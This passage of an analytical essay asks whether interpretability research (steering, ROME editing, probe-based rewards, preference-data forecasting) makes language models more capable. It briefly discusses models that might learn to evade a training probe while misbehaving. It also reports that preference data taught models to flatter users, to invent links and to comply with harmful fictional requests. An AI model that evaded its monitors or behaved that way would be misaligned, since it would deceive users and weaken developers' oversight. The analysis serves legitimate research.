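| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
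| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three maths tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but this figure matches their scores only if it includes QwQ-32B. The four purely distilled models average between 8% and 9%.

For models trained by reinforcement learning, steering was applied to only 5% to 12% of the tokens, and the choice of vector mattered. With two of these models, the researchers replaced one part of the method at a time. The full method closed about 77% of the gap on two of the tests. Picking a category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and steering along random directions made both models perform worse than no steering.

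Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new steps. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the hybrid needs the finished reasoning model at every token, and that model's choices carry information about the problem. If 60 tokens in a 500-token solution each receive one of 15 vectors, the choices could carry up to about 230 bits, far more than the answer to a typical maths problem. Venhoff and colleagues are probably right that so few interventions can't simply dictate the solution, but the base model still relies on a better model to identify where it is going wrong.

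The method also can't serve as a cheaper substitute for the reasoning model, because it needs that model to work. Anyone who can run the hybrid already has a model that scores higher, and has to run two models instead of one. The method is instead useful for diagnosing what training changes. A developer who knows that reinforcement learning mostly teaches timing might look for a cheaper way to teach it, though nobody has yet shown such a saving in a leading model.

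Researchers also disagree about the extent to which reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) review work in which a base model catches up with its reasoning version when both get enough attempts at each problem and need only one correct answer. This suggests that training made good solutions more frequent without making new ones possible. They also cite a study in which the trained models found solutions that the base model lacked. To reconcile these findings, they propose that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities when earlier fine-tuning has taught it the basic skills to combine.

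### Removing an obstacle

In November 2026, a far simpler intervention produced a much larger improvement. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths by editing its weights without any training. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small reasoning model that often repeats the same few lines until it reaches its length limit. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. The scores below are from *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026), which examined the edit.

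| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that ran out of space | 93.0% | 33.1% |

*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method, which Takehi and colleagues present as a new way to program networks, is a form of steering. Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, and used them to find the direction that loops share. It then changed the weights to push the model's activations against that direction, by an amount that depends on the current activations. The artificial texts worked much better than Qwen's own looping answers would have. Barry found that a standard optimisation method could choose the changes in a couple of one-minute runs and alter an eighth as many weights.

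The fix needed a correct diagnosis as well as the vector, and the instructions to Astra had already named looping as a possible problem. The looping model could already do the maths. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, but made no meaningful difference to that model's maths.

This is a capability gain by the ordinary definition, since the same small model solves many more problems and writes less, and it comes from a very direct use of a mechanism. The gain is large because the fault had hidden so much of what the model could do. A developer with a similar fault in a large model might remove it by further training, or by penalising repetition when the model chooses its words. Similar gains in the best models would depend on whether they have hidden faults of this kind that ordinary training leaves in place.

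### Does knowing where a fact is help to change it?

Knowledge editing is a cleaner test of whether understanding a model helps improve it, because the prediction is specific. If researchers can find where a model stores a fact, editing there should work best.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a version of activation patching to look for where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored one clean activation at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring the output of multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect. They concluded that these perceptrons store facts, with the subject acting as a key and its properties as the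 value.

Their editing method, ROME, rewrites one such entry. Let $W$ be the second weight matrix of a perceptron in those layers, $k$ the vector that enters it for "Space Needle", and $v$ an output that would make the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

where $C$ records which inputs the matrix usually receives. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, and $C$ keeps the change small for other common inputs. On a set of invented facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new fact every time. The change carried over to 96% of rephrased questions and left 75% of facts about similar subjects alone. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer managed 88% and 40%.

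In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the tracing results barely predict which layers are best to edit. This weakens what had looked like a clear case of a mechanism guiding an improvement. They edited facts at many different layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the success of each edit was almost unrelated to how strongly tracing had pointed to that layer for that fact. The choice of layer explained about 95% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result explained practically nothing more. They also tried several other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or making the model recall it despite the noise, and tracing explained at most about 3% more of the variation.

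This is less surprising given that every layer adds to the residual stream. An edit at layer 5 can supply "Paris" even if the model normally retrieves "Seattle" at layer 15, provided the new signal is strong enough. So the layer where the model stores the old answer isn't necessarily the easiest place to override it.

Later work suggests that location matters more for removing knowledge than for overriding it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) located the perceptrons that look up a fact and trained only these, leaving alone the later parts that turn the fact into an answer. The changes held up better when the researchers asked in a different format or tried to teach the old fact again. Choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, didn't make the changes more durable in this way. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested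 for making models forget hazardous information appear to hide it rather than remove it, and studying neurons helped show how.

The idea that a model stores each fact in one place has also weakened. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that edits interfere with each other as they accumulate. A long series of ROME edits made a model slowly forget earlier edits, and then ruined the model.

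Interpretability contributed something to ROME. ROME based its edits on a view of the multilayer perceptron as a store of keys and values, and these edits changed single facts better than fine-tuning did in the models of the time. Locating the facts within the model added little, although it had seemed the more impressive finding. Current assistants can read a new fact in the prompt or look it up, so their developers seldom have a reason to write one into the weights.

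### When steering is worth using

Steering is most efficient when someone needs to switch a behaviour on and off. A vector for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers and takes up about 8 kilobytes. A server can apply a different vector to every request, or change its strength halfway through an answer. A 200-token instruction takes up about 26 megabytes, because the same model stores about 131 kilobytes of keys and values for each token, though many requests can share one copy. These savings matter only if the vector works as well as the instruction, and on AxBench it mostly didn't. People who can use a model only through a company's website or API usually can't steer it.

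Having little data is a weaker reason to choose steering over fine-tuning than people often suppose. AxBench gave every trained method the same 144 examples, and LoRA still did more than twice as well as steering with a difference in means. Steering has the advantage when there are only a few pairs of examples, or none, as with an autoencoder feature or neuron that has already been identified. It also suits narrow behaviour that the model can already produce or suppress but that is hard to describe in words. For example, telling a model not to repeat itself may not help if it is already stuck in a loop.

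*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, recommends trying prompting, steering and probing first, and using more complicated methods only if these fail. For most behaviour, this means trying a prompt first.

Fine-tuning works better than steering when the model has to learn something it can't yet do, or when a task requires many changes at once and there are enough examples to teach them. In the reasoning experiments, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 97.5 on MATH500, while its steered base model scored 66.4. Fine-tuning is nearly always the better choice for leading developers, because they have the data and computing power to train, and steering would have to improve a model that training has already improved as far as it can.

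## Using a model's internals to guide its training

Steering changes a model after training. Developers can also read a model's activations before training ends, and use what they find to decide what to reward or which examples to include. In 2026 Goodfire published two demonstrations of this, the first results from the programme that McGrath described. A steering method from 2025 works on a similar principle.

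### How feature rewards work

Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can check the answer, as in maths or coding. Checking a biography for false statements is slower, because someone has to look up each claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to judge claims from a model's activations and used the probes' scores as the reward. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards.

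The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-following Google model with 12 billion parameters. The prompts were about 20,000 requests from Longfact++ for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma wrote four answers to each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger Google model, then listed the checkable claims and looked each one up twice with web search. Of about 5 million claims, it found support for 65% and labelled 23% unsupported, which count as hallucinations. The rest were unclear.

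Two probes learned from these labels to find hallucinations. Gemini also graded Gemma's attempts to repair its hallucinations, and two more probes learned from those grades.

1. Gemma answers a prompt. The first probe marks the stretches of text that make a factual claim.
2. The second probe estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination. Claims that score 70% or more go on to the next step.
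3. In a separate context, a prompt tells Gemma that a grader has flagged the claim. Gemma chooses whether to maintain the claim, retract it or correct it, and writes a short continuation that does so. It makes 32 attempts for each claim.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes each attempt. The third probe grades corrections from the copy's activations, and the fourth grades retractions. The frozen copy also judges whether the attempt is readable and specific, and an attempt that fails earns nothing or a small penalty.
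5. Training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Retracting a claim is easier than finding the right answer, so the researchers capped the reward for a retraction at 0.65. They also adjusted that reward during training to keep retractions near 40% of the total.

After training, the same probes can monitor the model as it writes, and the model adds its corrections to the answer. In one test, the model mentioned a raid on a logging operation while describing the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, then explained that the government had in fact seized company records. Later it wrongly said that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said. About 3% of answers failed in this way.

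### Where the 58% came from

The whole system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 prompts not used in training. The table divides this reduction into three parts, using averages calculated from the paper's counts for three runs.

| | Hallucinations per answer | Part of the 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
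| After subtracting the hallucinations that corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Most of the improvement came from putting corrections in the text while the model was still writing. A model that has just corrected a date is less likely to build another mistake on it, and may become more careful in general. The model also made slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64.

The 13-point figure already accounts for damage to true claims. The probes wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer, and the trained model retracted or "corrected" nearly all of these. The original Gemma had kept more than a third. Training didn't reward the model for keeping a flagged claim, so it probably learned to treat every flag as correct.

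Much of the reduction came without the new training. When the researchers gave the original Gemma the same monitor and put its corrections in the text, hallucinations fell by about 31%. Having the probes choose the best of 32 corrections accounts for only about one point of the 58%. With one correction per claim for both models, training added about 25 points to the reduction.

Training did make Gemma better at repairing mistakes. When corrections stayed outside the text, the original model fixed 4% and properly retracted 13% of the hallucinations that the probes caught. The trained model fixed 17% and properly retracted 36%.

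The 10-point part comes closest to a capability gain in the ordinary sense. The trained model hallucinates less even with the probes switched off, so this improvement needs no extra computation when the model is used. The model also makes about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so the improvement doesn't come from saying less. The other 48 points require probes and extra text every time someone uses the model. That may be worthwhile for a user who needs accurate answers, but this part of the improvement takes more computation.

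Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, and the score on the tenth, a general knowledge test called MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, describes this as no degradation, which slightly overstates the result. The benchmarks may also have been too crude to detect a loss. The original Gemma scored 23.3 on MATH in the researchers' test, while Google reports 83.8, so many of the failures may have come from the prompts or from how the scoring program extracted answers.

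Gemini supplied the training labels and measured the final result, so the measurement would miss any mistake Gemini makes consistently. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

### The cost, and a missing comparison

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the grader would have cost at least $344,064 over the first 300 training steps. Computing the probe rewards cost $3,818, about 90 times less.

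This comparison leaves out the cost of making the probes. Gemini had to check about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and grade about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the researchers' assumed price per search, and with one search per request, that comes to about $58,000. Including this cost, the probes reduce the expense of a single training run by a factor of between five and six. The saving would grow if a developer reused the probes.

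The paper includes one ordinary fine-tuning baseline, in which the researchers trained Gemma directly on the correction and retraction data. This reduced hallucinations by 39.4% with the monitor and corrections in the text, but the model's own rate of hallucination barely changed. They evaluated only one run, and a higher learning rate had produced gibberish.

Developers usually turn human or AI judgements into a reward by fine-tuning a language model to predict them. Training Gemma against such a reward model, built from the same Gemini grades, would be the more informative baseline, but the paper doesn't include it. An ordinary reward model also calculates its score from a language model's activations, so the probes differ mainly in leaving the model frozen and reading its middle layers. Without the comparison, it's unclear how much those differences helped. The paper also doesn't compare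 the probes with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The researchers compared the probes with Gemma's own stated judgement. They had the original model write 256 corrections for each hallucination, then selected one using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The corrections selected by the probes resolved 34% of the hallucinations that the monitor had caught, compared with 22% for those selected by Gemma's ratings. This suggests that the activations contain information Gemma doesn't use when asked directly. But the probes had learned from hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades and Gemma had seen none of them, which could explain part of the gap.

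The method counts as mechanistic interpretability under the broad definition, because it reads a model's internals. It doesn't meet the causal definition that Barez and colleagues use, because nobody had to find out how Gemma represents truth or change an activation to see what happened. A sceptic could fairly describe the probes as small reward models that need little compute.

### Whether training spoils the probe

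Rewarding a model for satisfying a probe may teach it to evade the probe while behaving as badly as before, and developers would then lose a way to check the model. Goodfire replies that its reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, so training can't improve the score by rearranging the activations they read, and that Gemma could change its behaviour more easily than it could evade the probes. The evidence supports this so far, since the monitor caught about 62% of hallucinations before training and 61% after. However, a model could still learn to write corrections that only look right, and Prasad and colleagues accept that evasion might appear with more training.

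### Forecasting what preference data will teach

In its second project, Goodfire examines the training data before training begins. In preference training, each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Developers want the model to learn what makes the preferred responses better, but it may also learn other traits they tend to share, such as bold text or flattery.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain why with a standard result about the best possible outcome of such training:

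$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability that the model gave response $y$ to prompt $x$ before training, and $\pi^*$ is the probability afterwards. The reward is $r$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. If several concepts each add to the reward, each one multiplies the probability by its own factor. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and an unintended pattern in the data adds 0.7 to the reward for responses with tables. Since $e^{0.7}$ is about 2, training doubles the probability of a response with a table relative to an equally good one without.

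To find such concepts in advance, the researchers run the responses through the model and use a sparse autoencoder to list the active features. They group features that tend to occur together, and group the pairs of responses by topic. For each combination they calculate

$$\Delta = \bar u_{\text{inside}} - \bar u_{\text{outside}}$$

where $u$ measures how much more often the features appear in the preferred response than in the rejected one. The first average covers pairs on the chosen topic and the second covers all the others. Suppose that, in pairs about fictional crimes, features for refusing appear in 20% of preferred responses and 60% of rejected ones, a difference of −40 points. If the difference is +5 points in the rest of the data, $\Delta$ is −45 points, and the forecast is that training will make the model refuse less often on that topic.

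The researchers tested their forecasts by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used for its open model Olmo 3. Forecasts that started from a type of response accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes after training ($R^2$ = 0.9). Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%. Some of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

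The test that produced this impressive $R^2$ of 0.9 was fairly easy. It measured changes in the autoencoder's features on prompts from Dolci itself, and a developer cares more about behaviour on new prompts. A language model could also read the pairs and predict what they teach. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which announced the work in June 2026, argues that such a model would have to guess at what the autoencoder measures, but doesn't compare the two methods.

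Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) address the same problem by averaging a model's activations over the candidate data. Before training the model on that data, they add the average to its activations as it runs, to see whether biases or unsafe behaviour appear.

### Tracing and repairing a regression

Preference training on Dolci improved general ability but made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The forecasts identified pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused, often because the prompt presented the request as fiction. For example, when asked to explain how a character in a thriller could illegally modify a gun, a model refused before preference training but tried to help afterwards. According to Ai2, Goodfire could trace the fault to individual examples because the preference data, training recipe and intermediate versions of Olmo are all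 public.

Goodfire's earlier *Probe-Based Data Attribution* found a similar fault, using probes to identify the preference examples that taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with certain harmful requests. Retraining without those examples significantly reduced the behaviour.

For Dolci, Bhalla and colleagues compared removing data with several other repairs. The most reliable was to change the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,s(x,y)$$

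The score $s$ measures how strongly a response expresses an unwanted concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign rewards a concept that developers want more of, such as refusing dangerous requests. This can teach a model more of a behaviour than the original data would have, whereas filtering can only stop it from learning something.

The researchers tried the repairs on Olmo-3-7B, Olmo-3.1-32B and two Llama models, the larger with 70 billion parameters. Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without making them refuse harmless ones. The repaired models kept much of the general improvement from preference training. Goodfire's announcement makes a slightly stronger claim, describing a similar performance gain without the loss of safety.

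Goodfire also says that training on the repaired data improves both safety and performance, which is true in comparison with the model before preference training. But ordinary preference training on the unrepaired data already produces the performance gain, and the repair preserves most of it. The repair therefore corrects unwanted behaviour with little loss of ability, but it does not make the model more capable than ordinary preference training does.

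The same method might still make models more capable. A developer who finds a fault before training avoids paying for a failed run, and could search for examples that teach bad mathematics the same way they search for examples that weaken refusals. Goodfire hasn't yet reported how much computing power the forecasts save.

Finding a fault was also easier than fixing it. The forecasts revealed several odd behaviours that Dolci teaches, including one that developers would be unlikely to test for, which is writing stories where a character passes gas in a pond and kills the fish. The forecasts also showed that training taught the model to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions, to recognise which benchmark a question came from, and to supply web links on sensitive topics that were almost always invented. The researchers tried to prevent these four behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. All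 four fell on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was partial.

One reason is that concepts overlap. When the researchers penalised one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds usually declined too. Sparse autoencoder features were more precise than ordinary probes here, but they reduced the formatting less. Strengthening a trait can also make a model less capable. As the researchers increased the reward for playfulness, the model became more playful and its general benchmark scores fell roughly in proportion.

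### Steering during training

Preventative steering pushes a model towards an unwanted trait while it trains. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study of directions in a model's activations that control traits such as flattery and a tendency to make things up. The method adds the trait's steering vector to every activation at one layer.

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model on useful medical conversations that also contain a lot of flattery. During fine-tuning, it adds a vector that makes the model flatter people, so training is less likely to change the weights to produce flattery. Removing the vector afterward also removes the flattery.

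In experiments on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, preventative steering kept the traits down with little or no loss on MMLU. Steering against the traits after normal fine-tuning reduced general ability more. Preventative steering is a clearer use of mechanistic interpretability than feature rewards, because the researchers had shown that adding the vector changes the model's behaviour. But it prevents a side effect of fine-tuning and doesn't make the model better at anything it could already do.

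Bhalla and colleagues tried a related approach on the safeguards that Dolci weakened. They first steered the model while it trained on the preferred responses, in order to strengthen refusal. This worked poorly, and the refusal vector had less effect on the model afterwards. They suspect that the model learned to work around the intervention because the data trained it in the opposite direction. Steering on the rejected responses, so that the vector accounted for the refusals in them, worked better. Changing the reward was still more reliable, perhaps because it leaves open how the model changes to reach the goal, instead of forcing a change at one layer.

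### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods improves a state-of-the-art model. The largest model in the experiments was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024, and the feature-reward experiment used a 12-billion-parameter model. Leading developers train on far more varied data than these experiments used, and may already catch many of the same faults with ordinary tests.

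Goodfire may now get to try its tools on stronger models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire researchers will work inside the company on monitoring and debugging training runs. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside groups that will independently evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring systems. The announcement presents the work as oversight, not as a way to increase capability. But if the researchers find that a batch of data is teaching a model something harmful, OpenAI could also use that finding to train a better model.

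The access may also be limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but thinks the pilot falls short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

The Information reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic, about an acquisition or a partnership. Its article *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work. Cammarata's claim that networks are less tangled than they look is a reason to hope for better tools, but it doesn't show that existing tools improve training. OpenAI had not publicly reported using Goodfire's methods to make a model more capable.

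## What evidence would count either way

If OpenAI announced that Goodfire's tools had improved a model by exposing a fault, the argument would probably continue, because a sceptic could say that ordinary tests would have found the fault a week later. If OpenAI announced nothing, a supporter could say that the best results are secret. These replies would be harder to make if both sides had agreed beforehand on what evidence would change their minds.

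### A test both sides could accept

A gain from interpretability would be hard to dispute if it met five conditions.

1. Researchers name a finding about the inside of a trained model, and write it down before anyone tests a change based on it.
2. The change follows from the finding, so that an engineer who believed something else about the mechanism would have built something different.
3. The unchanged model, or the best rival method, gets the same compute and the same tuning effort.
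4. The gain holds as models grow.
5. A leading developer uses the change in one of the most capable models of its time.

The second condition is the hardest to check. One way is to replace the finding with a false one. For example, if researchers find 50 attention heads that matter and engineers design a training method around them, someone could repeat the training with 50 heads chosen at random. Ma and Okazaki ran a control like this in their work on retrieval heads, and the random heads gave the better result with one of their models.

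The third condition matters because unequal tuning can make a new method look better than an equally good baseline. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary from one setting to the next with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the best of 5 settings will score about 0.6 points above the mean, and the best of 50 about 1.1 points above it. A researcher who tries 50 settings for the new method and 5 for the baseline will therefore see the new method lead by about half a point on average.

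To check the fourth condition, researchers need runs at several sizes. Suppose a change improves a model as much as 30% more compute would in a training run of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, 22% more at $10^{21}$ and 15% more at $10^{22}$. If that trend continued, the benefit would disappear by about $10^{24}$. Leading models may be trained with far more compute than that. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), so training one of them could take up to 10,000 times as much compute as a test at $10^{22}$.

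Improvements can also become more useful with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes some that do little for small models, or even harm them, but help more as compute grows. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design is worth as much as multiplying compute by 1.1 at $10^{20}$ operations and by 4 at $10^{25}$. A failed small experiment therefore doesn't prove the sceptic right. Most interpretability researchers outside the large companies can afford only small runs, so they may have abandoned changes that would have helped a large model.

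Each of the best cases so far misses a different condition. OpenAI put the sink term into gpt-oss but published no comparison with a version that lacks it. Alibaba published comparisons for gated attention, but its team seems to have found the gate through ordinary experiments. Hybrid architectures work in large models, but developers would probably have developed them without the research on induction heads.

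To accept this test, sceptics would have to count a reduction in compute as a gain, even if the new model can do nothing the old one couldn't. Supporters would have to stop counting Olah's influence on how engineers think, unless it led to a change that someone can name. Both sides would also need to agree on the smallest gain that counts, which requires a common unit.

### Measuring the gain in compute

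That unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement. It relies on the regular way in which pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, falls as developers use more compute:

$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, $aC^{-b}$, is the reducible loss.

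Suppose $b$ is 0.05, and a new design cuts the reducible loss by 1% at the same compute. To get the same cut with the old design, a developer would have to raise compute from $C$ to $C'$, where

$$\left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{-0.05} = 0.99 \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{1}{0.99}\right)^{20} \approx 1.22$$

The 1% cut in loss is therefore equivalent to using about 22% more compute. The figure is this large because loss falls slowly as compute increases.

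The answer depends heavily on $b$ and on which loss fell by 1%. If $b$ were 0.1, the same cut would be worth only 11% more compute. If the total loss is 2.0 and $E$ is 1.5, then 1% of the total is 4% of the reducible part, and a cut of that size would be worth 2.3 times the compute at the original value of $b$. A researcher who reports "a 1% improvement in loss" without saying which loss could mean either the total or the reducible part.

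The AI company Magic published such a comparison in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It plots the error of Magic's models against compute, fits a curve, and uses the curve to calculate how much compute Magic's models would need to match other companies' open models. By this method, Magic needed 47 times less compute than NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to predict private code equally well. The factor was 35 on research papers and 15 on mathematical reasoning. The compute-equivalent gain between the same two models can therefore vary widely with the text used, and a company can choose which text to emphasise. Magic also compared whole training recipes, which can't isolate the effect of any one change. A test of the effect of interpretability would have to keep everything else in the recipe the same.

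Some improvements can't be measured in this unit. If the old design breaks down above a certain size and the new one doesn't, no amount of extra compute will let the old design match the new one, so the factor is undefined. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that many changes to model design helped mainly in this way, by making larger training runs possible.

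The developer also has to pay for the research. Take a training run that costs $100 million, and suppose the new design makes each step 3% slower. Reaching the old loss now costs

$$\$100\text{ million} \times \frac{1.03}{1.22} \approx \$84\text{ million}$$

which saves $16 million. If ten researchers at $1 million each spent a year finding the mechanism and used $4 million of compute, the project cost $14 million. It comes out $2 million ahead on the first run, and further ahead if later models use the same design.

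Even if interpretability produced a real gain, spending $14 million on it might still have slowed the developer down, because another use of the money might have produced a larger gain. If spending the same money on cleaning up the training data had given a compute-equivalent gain of 1.3, the run would have cost $77 million, and the developer would have come out $9 million ahead.

Patel and Han's results suggest how much the alternatives to interpretability have improved models. They trained small models on every combination of public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ operations, six years of better data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times. If progress was steady, a 22% gain equals about eleven months of public work on model recipes, or about six months of public work on data. A 22%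 gain from one interpretability finding would therefore be major by the field's standards. But Patel and Han warn that better data may matter less in large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text.

They also found that the gains from data and recipes were mostly independent, so a company that has enough researchers and chips can work on both. The comparison matters most when either is scarce.

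### Estimating the counterfactual contribution

Even if a change meets all five conditions, it might have appeared soon without the interpretability work. Nobody can rerun history to check, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence.

Independent rediscovery gives the most direct estimate of how much later an improvement would have come without interpretability. Suppose an interpretability team publishes a new design in January, and a second team, which started before January and didn't look inside a model, publishes the same design in May. The first team was then about four months ahead. A developer that trains a new leading model every six months would have gained the improvement at most one model earlier. Rediscovery is informative only if the second team didn't know about the first team's work. After publication anyone can copy the idea, so the lack of a later rediscovery doesn't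 show that the idea was hard to find.

Publication dates can rule out influence more easily than they can establish it. Anthropic's 2022 paper on induction heads can't have inspired the 2021 work on the delta rule. The paper could have influenced a design from 2023, but the dates alone don't show that it did. Researchers also talk to each other before they publish, so a gap of a few weeks in either direction shows very little.

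A citation of interpretability research is stronger evidence of influence when it justifies a particular design choice than when it only gives background. If engineers write that they placed a component at layer 2 because patching had shown that the relevant step happens there, readers can at least tell which choice the finding is supposed to have changed. A missing citation is weak evidence against influence, because engineers also get ideas from talks and colleagues, and the companies with the best models publish few of their designs.

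The designers know what they read and when, but they don't know what they would have done without it, and after a success they may remember the work as more orderly than it was. Hazy Research gave interpretability generous credit in its post about Hyena, but it credited two other lines of research in the same sentence. Notes and messages from before the results came in would be better evidence than a later interview, as would testimony from engineers who had tried the interpretability tools and had no wish to credit them.

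A randomised trial could measure what the tools contribute. The organisers would give every team the same model, the same compute and a month to improve it, but let only half of them use probes, patching and sparse autoencoders. They would then retrain each team's best design at a larger size and compare the gains. The number of teams needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

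$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the teams' gains and $\delta$ is the average difference the tools make. If gains vary by 10 percentage points from team to team and the tools add 5, each group needs 63 teams. No company has 126 spare research teams, but AI agents could take their place, as long as nobody assumes that the result also holds for people.

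Such a trial would test the tools, not the field's accumulated findings. The teams without tools would still know about induction heads and attention sinks. A month would also be too short to capture a discovery that takes a year to make and another year to apply. If the tools made no difference, a supporter could fairly say the trial had missed interpretability's most likely contribution.

### What the interpretability teams are trying to do

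Nobody has run a trial like this, so most people judge by what the large companies have announced. Their interpretability teams don't claim to be working on capability. The aims that Google DeepMind's team set out in December 2025 and Anthropic's in December 2026 were both directed at safety problems. Researchers elsewhere often judge the field by its contribution to safety too. The central question of the survey by Barez and colleagues is whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

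An interpretability team looking for signs of deception will rarely test whether its findings save compute, and its managers won't expect it to. This makes the lack of announced capability gains less surprising, and sceptics can't count all such work as failed attempts to improve models.

The teams' stated aims also don't show that nobody is trying to use interpretability to make models more capable. They describe one team in each company, and a pretraining engineer at the same company can use the same probe to choose data. Companies also have a reputational reason to describe interpretability as safety work. OpenAI likewise presents its arrangement with Goodfire as oversight. But a company that expected large savings from interpretability would probably move more researchers into it, and some of them would mention this to friends or put it on their CVs.

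### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A large secret gain in pretraining should show up in a model's loss even if the company never explains it. Outsiders had little chance to look for one until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's log-perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed that developers use this measure of loss to agree on shared safety standards.

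In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains log-perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and take the negative logarithm. They do the same for every token in a test text and average the results. A lower number means better predictions.

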